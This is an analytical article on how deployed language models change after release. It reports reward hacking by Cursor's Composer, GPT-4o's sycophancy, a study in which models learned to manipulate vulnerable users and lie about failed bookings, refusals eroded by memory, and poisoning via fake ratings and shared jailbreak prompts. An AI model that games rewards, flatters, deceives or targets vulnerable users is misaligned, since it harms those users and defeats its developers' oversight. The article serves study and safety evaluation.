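The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. At first, Cursor threw out examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 30% of the time. Valid attempts then score −0.4 on average, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though they earn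 no reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second exploit, Composer asked the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward came from its edits, so asking let it avoid a penalty. This exploit was harder to spot because a good programmer also asks when a request is unclear. But the reward never made asking worse than editing, however clear the request was, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

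Tab's reward has a similar feature, since showing nothing always scores 0. This works as intended for Tab, because autocomplete should show nothing when its confidence is low, but an agent asked to fix a bug should usually try to fix it.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since it can take advantage of a flaw at any step between the user's reaction and the final score. But they argue that real users also make exploits easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports.

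Their own examples only partly support this argument. It holds if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases the reward did not. Users probably disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but this did not lower the score enough to stop either behaviour. Cursor caught the second exploit by tracking how often Composer made edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the first. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the model began to leave long reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal tool. The team noticed such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

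Real users provide evidence that a simulation lacks, such as whether they keep the code. This helps most when a fault is obvious, appears quickly and annoys the user, as a crash does. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour, so that feedback won't reflect a security hole that nobody finds for six months. Users may even reward a fault if they enjoy it, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025.

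### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's statement the following week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

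Unlike Composer, which learned continuously, GPT-4o changed through separate updates. OpenAI had released five major ones in about a year, testing each new checkpoint before release. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. The training used several reward signals, including whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it.

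The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. Each reply's total reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

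| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

If two changes each shift the weight by 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both. A developer who tested each change separately would see no problem.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined GPT-4o update, which run the model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. They therefore had the same bias as the new reward signal and were not the independent check on it that they should have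 been.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had reportedly won the A/B tests because users returned more often. In both accounts, staff had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data.

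OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend of April 26 and 27 and concluded that it was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday, April 28, it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing other faults.

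OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up can miss because people give it before they know how the advice turned out. Outside experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought that fully removing sycophancy would require larger changes in how developers train models.

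### Manipulation aimed at a few users

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but a model that behaved badly only with certain people might escape attention for much longer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such a model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated its responses as good or bad. A method called KTO, which needs only such ratings, then trained the model to produce more responses like those rated good, and the next round began with the updated model. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four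 settings.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after the user did it | Leave out the dangers |
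| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none outside the risky-advice setting. Larger models developed similar behaviour, as seen in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Background details suggested that these vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because the other 98% would have disliked such encouragement. Two per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10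 million people.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity largely missed the harmful behaviour because they did not contain the cues that triggered it. Training often had no effect on the model's scores, even when all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting with 2% vulnerable users, the scores were no different from the original model's.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results:

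- Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful.

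When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, so its reasoning might sound caring to a developer who read it. Such reasoning is weak evidence about the model's aims, because researchers have found that it does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent users in general, and that the risky-advice setting was unrealistic because harmful acts reliably led to pleasant experiences. They argue that the 2% result makes these problems less important, since only a small minority of users needs to react this way. That is a fair reply about how many such users there are, but real ones may be harder to identify because a chatbot would have to infer their character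 traits from conversations or stored memories, whereas the simulated users came with relevant traits. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but the 2% figure does not estimate how many real users are vulnerable.

### When a released model changes its next training data

Williams and colleagues kept their users' preferences fixed from round to round. Real people adapt to a product, so each new version learns from data that earlier versions helped to create. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it affects its own outcome. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

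In their notation, D(θ) is the data that result from releasing a model with weights θ. Repeated retraining chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on the data produced by the previous release:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t)).

Suppose a single number, θ, sets how enthusiastic a chatbot sounds. People who have never used it prefer an average enthusiasm of 1, but users get used to what they hear, so after a release their average preference is 1 + 0.5θ. If the loss is ½(z − θ)², where z is the enthusiasm a user prefers, the best new θ is the average of the latest preferences.

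| Release | Chatbot's enthusiasm, θ | Users' average preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Fourth | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 |

Each retraining halves the remaining distance to 2. At 2, retraining no longer changes the model, because it already fits the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. The chatbot then matches its users' preferences on average, so the developer can't tell from its loss that it has doubled those preferences. To detect the doubling, the developer would need to compare users with a group of people who had not been using the chatbot.

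Retraining is certain to settle if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as the weights or the data change. In the example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 1, so the condition holds. If users' preference were 1 + 1.5θ instead, successive values would be 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and would keep growing. If it were 1 − θ, they would alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts can alternate like this. When an app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, so the app then predicts clear traffic and they all return.

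Cursor's cycle is closer to taking one training step between releases than to retraining fully each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for single gradient steps, though it requires the model to influence the data less. Neither result strictly covers neural networks, and neither does the regret guarantee for online learning. The theory identifies what can make a feedback loop unstable, but it cannot guarantee that a product like Composer will stabilize.

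A stable model does not always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that would land heads 70% of the time if nobody predicted the result, but lands heads more often when a model predicts heads more confidently. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which matches how often heads then comes up. A model that predicts 83% has a lower average squared error, even though heads comes up only 77% of the time, because its prediction makes the result less uncertain. A model that learns from the reactions it causes can likewise score better by changing people instead of serving them better. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting did this by making users more likely to do what would later earn it a good rating.

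More recent theory gives conditions under which retraining is stable. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of what a model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a product. If the training also includes a suitable penalty on large weights, retraining converges to the direction of this stable part, however strongly the model influences the rest. In the runaway example with 1 + 1.5θ, a penalty that halves each newly trained value would make the sequence settle at 2. The result covers only the direction of the weights, so a model might rank products correctly but still exaggerate the differences between them. Retraining could also converge on a stable but undesirable signal, such as a lasting taste for flattery.

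### Deliberate corruption through feedback

Some users may try to change a model on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Tan and colleagues cite as a failure of continual learning. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its release in March 2016 and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but its public apology did not explain how Tay learned. In some of the offensive posts, Tay was repeating users' words because they had told it to, which requires no learning. It is therefore unclear whether Tay's weights changed. The case is good evidence that hostile users will quickly find a public chatbot's weaknesses, but weaker evidence about the effects of online updates.

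An attacker can do lasting damage through ratings only if the developer trains on them. In federated learning, an attacker may be able to send an arbitrary change to the weights, whereas someone rating responses can only reward or punish what the model has already written. But the attacker also writes the request, so they can partly get around this limit by leading the model towards the response they want and then approving it.

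The number of fake ratings an attacker needs depends on how many honest people rate the same kind of response. Suppose a service receives a million ratings a day, but only 200 concern a false claim about a small company, and 180 of those are negative. An attacker who adds 300 positive ratings from fake accounts supplies 0.03% of the day's total, but positive ratings on that claim now outnumber negative ones by 320 to 180. As with Gboard's models for less common languages, the attacker needs a majority only in a small part of the data.

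Williams and colleagues list malicious ratings as one reason feedback can be misleading, though they did not simulate attackers in their experiments. They compare the targeted behaviour in their models to a backdoor and point out that users could create one by accident. If a product remembers its users, one person's feedback might teach the model to behave harmfully only with people who share that person's profile.

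A developer can limit how much any one account affects training, much as clipping limits the effect of each phone in federated learning, but an attacker can open more accounts. Requiring a payment or an established history makes that harder. Developers can also base rewards on what people do, such as keeping the model's edit in their code. This may be harder to fake than a thumbs-up, though a script could keep edits in a project that nobody uses. Filters can remove positive ratings of plainly harmful responses. They are less useful against a false claim about a small company, which may look ordinary if the filter can't check the facts.

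## Changes around the model: memory, instructions and serving software

When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI first responded with a new system prompt, which changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Changes like this can also happen by accident. Stored notes, a line of instructions, a router that picks the wrong model or a bug in the serving software can each change what users see. In the earlier formula, these are mostly changes from E to E′.

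### Memory and long histories

Suppose an AI assistant in a medical practice stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medicines, and the assistant's reply includes details from the first patient's notes. By then, the system has collected enough material for a search to return the wrong record, even though nobody has attacked it.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how often this happens as memory grows. They first ran an email assistant through the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company, from the period when it was nearing collapse. Unsafe replies mounted up with or without memory, and the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive, so the trend did not isolate memory's effect. They then held the inputs fixed:

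1. The assistant processes a certain number of messages and saves its memory.
2. The researchers ask it 40 test questions, without letting it store them.
3. They ask the same questions with no memory at all.
4. They count a failure only if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something in memory.

They repeated this after every 200 messages. In two invented workplaces, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search the whole history, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that favours recent messages. Most of the increase remained when they shuffled the messages, so the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

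These rates are much too high to use as forecasts for real products. The researchers chose questions on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. A person checked a sample and found that only 81 of the 161 failures it had attributed to memory were genuine.

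In a second experiment, which needed no judge, the researchers gave coding agents 20 tasks, planted unique passwords in their files and searched the agents' output for those passwords. They also filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes. Leaks increased with the amount of notes in all seven combinations of model and agent program. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in 10% of tasks in one program and 30% in another, a difference of only four tasks.

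Memory can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent presumably tried to comply but failed. The result resembles the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning, except that the weights never changed, so removing the strategies should restore the refusals. It is unclear whether the strategies themselves caused the drop or any long technical text would have.

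Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from their records. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent learned to reward hack without any training. Its memory linked refunds with good ratings, and it began offering refunds that nobody had requested.

For chatbots, the best evidence comes from real conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chats from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models answered with no chat history, with a student's full history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done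 anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

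In three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. A developer who tests a chatbot on blank accounts would miss the effect. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that the effect is avoidable.

*PersistBench* (2026) removed the stored memories from 200 test cases designed to bring out sycophancy. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five models tested, to an average of about 30%. Memory may therefore have added to GPT-4o's flattery after its April 2025 update, which also changed how the model used memory.

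### Edited instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software that feeds Grok its input added old instructions by mistake. They stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. The company said the underlying language model was not the cause.

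xAI's engineers removed instructions one at a time to find the harmful ones. They blamed three: to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under a post about gardening, matching the tone would do no harm. In a thread of extremist posts, it led Grok to repeat the extremism. The damage thus depended on both the instructions and the inputs, and a test that used only polite questions could have missed it.

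xAI said it normally tests both the model and the complete bot before a release, but it did not explain how this update got through. Its account may also be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The new instruction and the old ones pushed in the same direction, and xAI's statement does not separate their effects.

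The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a cleaner test of Grok's instructions. Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, the interface that other software uses, with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the July 11 prompt, more than half of the answers moved to the right. If the model behind the API stayed the same, the instructions alone explain the shift. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the instructions had a limited effect.

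Instructions with no political content can also have side effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to use no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Anthropic had added it mainly because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but users of older models got it too.

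### Routing and reduced precision

Some products use a router to choose between several models for each request, so behaviour can change even if every model stays the same. Suppose a large model makes errors on 4% of requests and a small one on 12%. If the router sends 60% of requests to the large model and the rest to the small one, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 12% = 7.2%. If the router fails and everything goes to the small model, the error rate rises to 12%.

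When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the "autoswitcher" that chose a model for each ChatGPT query broke for part of a day. Chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In the full post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman also promised to adjust how the autoswitcher chose models and to show users more clearly which model was answering.

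Rerouting can also be deliberate. According to a notice quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, automated cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users of that coding model to another model. OpenAI was still planning notifications to tell users when this happened, so they could have blamed the model they had chosen for another model's work.

A company can also save money by storing each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantization. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest one available, which changes the weights slightly without any training. Most responses may stay much the same, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that quantization might affect a model's safety or introduce biases.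 Safety tests of the full-precision model would not detect these effects.

### Faults in the serving software

Claude users complained of worse responses in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed requests made this error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Once that happened, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some people had a run of poor responses while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet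 4 requests.

A second bug, introduced on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug affected how the software picked the next token. The software normally discards very unlikely candidates and chooses at random among the rest. Some parts of it used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009 are different in 32 bits but round to the same value in the 16-bit format Anthropic used, so two parts could rank the same tokens differently. Sometimes the most likely token was dropped from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate sorting routine. The same prompt could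 then work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems for several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a benchmark score may barely move. Suppose a model scores 90% normally and 80% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, the average would fall by 0.08 points, far less than the normal variation between test runs. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 1.6 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and symptoms differed between types of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

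Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. The following spring, the company again took weeks to explain a decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The instruction about length was one of three causes. Another was a deliberate change on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

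The remaining cause was a bug in the handling of conversation history. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save computation, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds of the program from the public's. Anthropic has since said that more staff will use the exact public version, and that it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

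### How outsiders detect a silent change

An outsider can ask a model the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Because the answers are partly random, the samples have to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time in March and 50% in June. With 100 answers from each month, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, it is about 4.5 standard errors, which is almost certainly a real change.

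Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made this kind of comparison famous in July 2023. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that calls every number prime would score 100% and one that calls every number composite would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. The drop mainly reflected a change in the model's habitual answer, not the large loss of capability that many readers had inferred.

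Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test and reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Such changes of habit can matter to users. In the same study, the June version often added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly in other software.

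Later methods use more carefully chosen inputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses inputs on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the model scores one token at 5.01 and the other at 5.00, a change of 0.02 can reverse their order and so change the output. On most other inputs, the same change would have no visible effect. The method needs only the model's output and costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. It can show that something has changed, but not whether the model has become better or worse.

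When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare it with what a company sells under that name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that can detect when a company serves a 4-bit version instead of the original. The method avoids specially constructed questions because a dishonest company could recognise them and send only those to the real model.

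Honest companies also run the same model with different hardware and settings, which can cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for these differences, then counts the responses that are still very unlikely to have come from the genuine model. It met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest services it tested. It needed a few hundred requests, costing cents in total, to detect when another model was supplying 10% of the responses.

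An audit of an API can still miss changes in a product built on it. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, for example, did not affect Anthropic's API. Stella Laurenzo instead examined logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 actions, and found that it had shifted from reading code first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's explanation does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's audit, but the symptoms match closely. These logs come from real use, so a change in the tasks people bring can look like a change in the product.

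An auditor may not have a single current version to test. Anthropic fixed the history bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, which runs on users' own computers, so anyone who had not updated could still have had the bug. A phone offline for a month may also still have last month's keyboard model. An auditor who records only the date of each response could mistake a difference between two installed versions for a change over time.

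## Why a larger number of users reveals rare behaviour

A product can seem to change after release even if its weights, instructions and software are the same as they were in testing. A developer may test ten thousand conversations while the public holds a hundred million, so a response too rare to appear in the tests can occur regularly in public use. The rate r(M, D, E) is the same in both cases, and only the number of responses differs.

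Suppose each conversation has the same chance p of showing some behaviour, whatever happens in the others. The chance that one conversation does not show it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n conversations shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the average number of cases is np. For a behaviour with a p of one in a million, this gives:

| Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
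|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 100 |

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million conversations, a developer that tests 10,000 conversations would miss it about 99 times out of 100. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At one case per million messages, that volume would produce about 2,500 cases a day.

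### What a clean test rules out

In practice, the developer does not know p and has to infer it from the tests. If 10,000 conversations show no case, p could be zero, or it could be just small enough for a clean result to be unsurprising. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out only values of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The cut-off is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the cut-off is

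p ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, it could still occur 30,000 times in 100 million conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests in which the behaviour never appears.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 test conversations were in Welsh, for example, the limit for those conversations would be 3%. The article also warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is, because the true rate may be far below the upper limit of 3/n.

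*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. Suppose an automated judge recognises only half of a chatbot's bad responses. If it finds none in 10,000 responses, the upper limit on the rate of bad responses it can recognise is 0.03%, so the upper limit for all bad responses is 0.06%.

### When conversations are not independent

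These calculations treat conversations as independent draws from one fixed mix of queries, which stops being true when users share prompts. Suppose someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals half the time and would normally come up once in 100 million conversations. It would then produce an average of half a harmful response per 100 million conversations. If that person posts the prompt on a forum and 20,000 people each try it once, they will get about 10,000 harmful responses. The prompt's elicitation probability is still one half, but the prompt now makes up a much larger share of the traffic.

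A set of tests can also contain fewer independent trials than it seems to. A developer might run 100 prompts 100 times each and count 10,000 tests. If one kind of prompt makes up 2% of the traffic and triggers the behaviour every time, a random set of 100 prompts would omit that kind 13% of the time, and repeating the other prompts would not reveal the behaviour. For a behaviour that depends mainly on the prompt, the n in the rule of three is closer to 100 than to 10,000, so the upper limit on the behaviour's rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

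Failures often depend heavily on the prompt. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, the model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when one fraction was 2/7. On another problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when one number was 35. A test that omitted these values would have made both models look much more reliable than they were.

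### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how likely each query was to cause one. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly show a refusal, just as it would if the model always refused. But the request's elicitation probability, meaning its chance of producing a failure, is 0.0001 rather than zero, and this can serve as a warning. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures among far more queries than they test.

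They forecast three quantities for n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

- The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. It measures how well the most effective query works.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one case if users send each query once.

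If each of n queries has the same probability p of producing the behaviour, the aggregate risk, or the chance that at least one of them produces it, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This can be high even when every query looks safe. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

To forecast any of the three, Jones and colleagues need to know how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability to a score,

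ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher ψ, and any value of ψ converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect the top scores to follow a simple pattern. For many distributions, the share S of queries that score above ψ eventually falls exponentially as ψ rises, which means that

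log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is a negative number and b is a constant. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query.
2. Convert the probabilities to scores and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these ten scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

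Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points is enough to illustrate the method.

| Position | −log p | ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
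| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to ψ, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. In the test, the most effective query worked about once in 10,000 attempts. The most effective of 100,000 queries is forecast to work about once in 60 attempts. Extending log p in a straight line would have given a probability of 100% for 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at the next point.

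### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly from the model without sampling thousands of responses. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten.

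The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten, or about 250, for the baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer would be unwise to rely on any single forecast.

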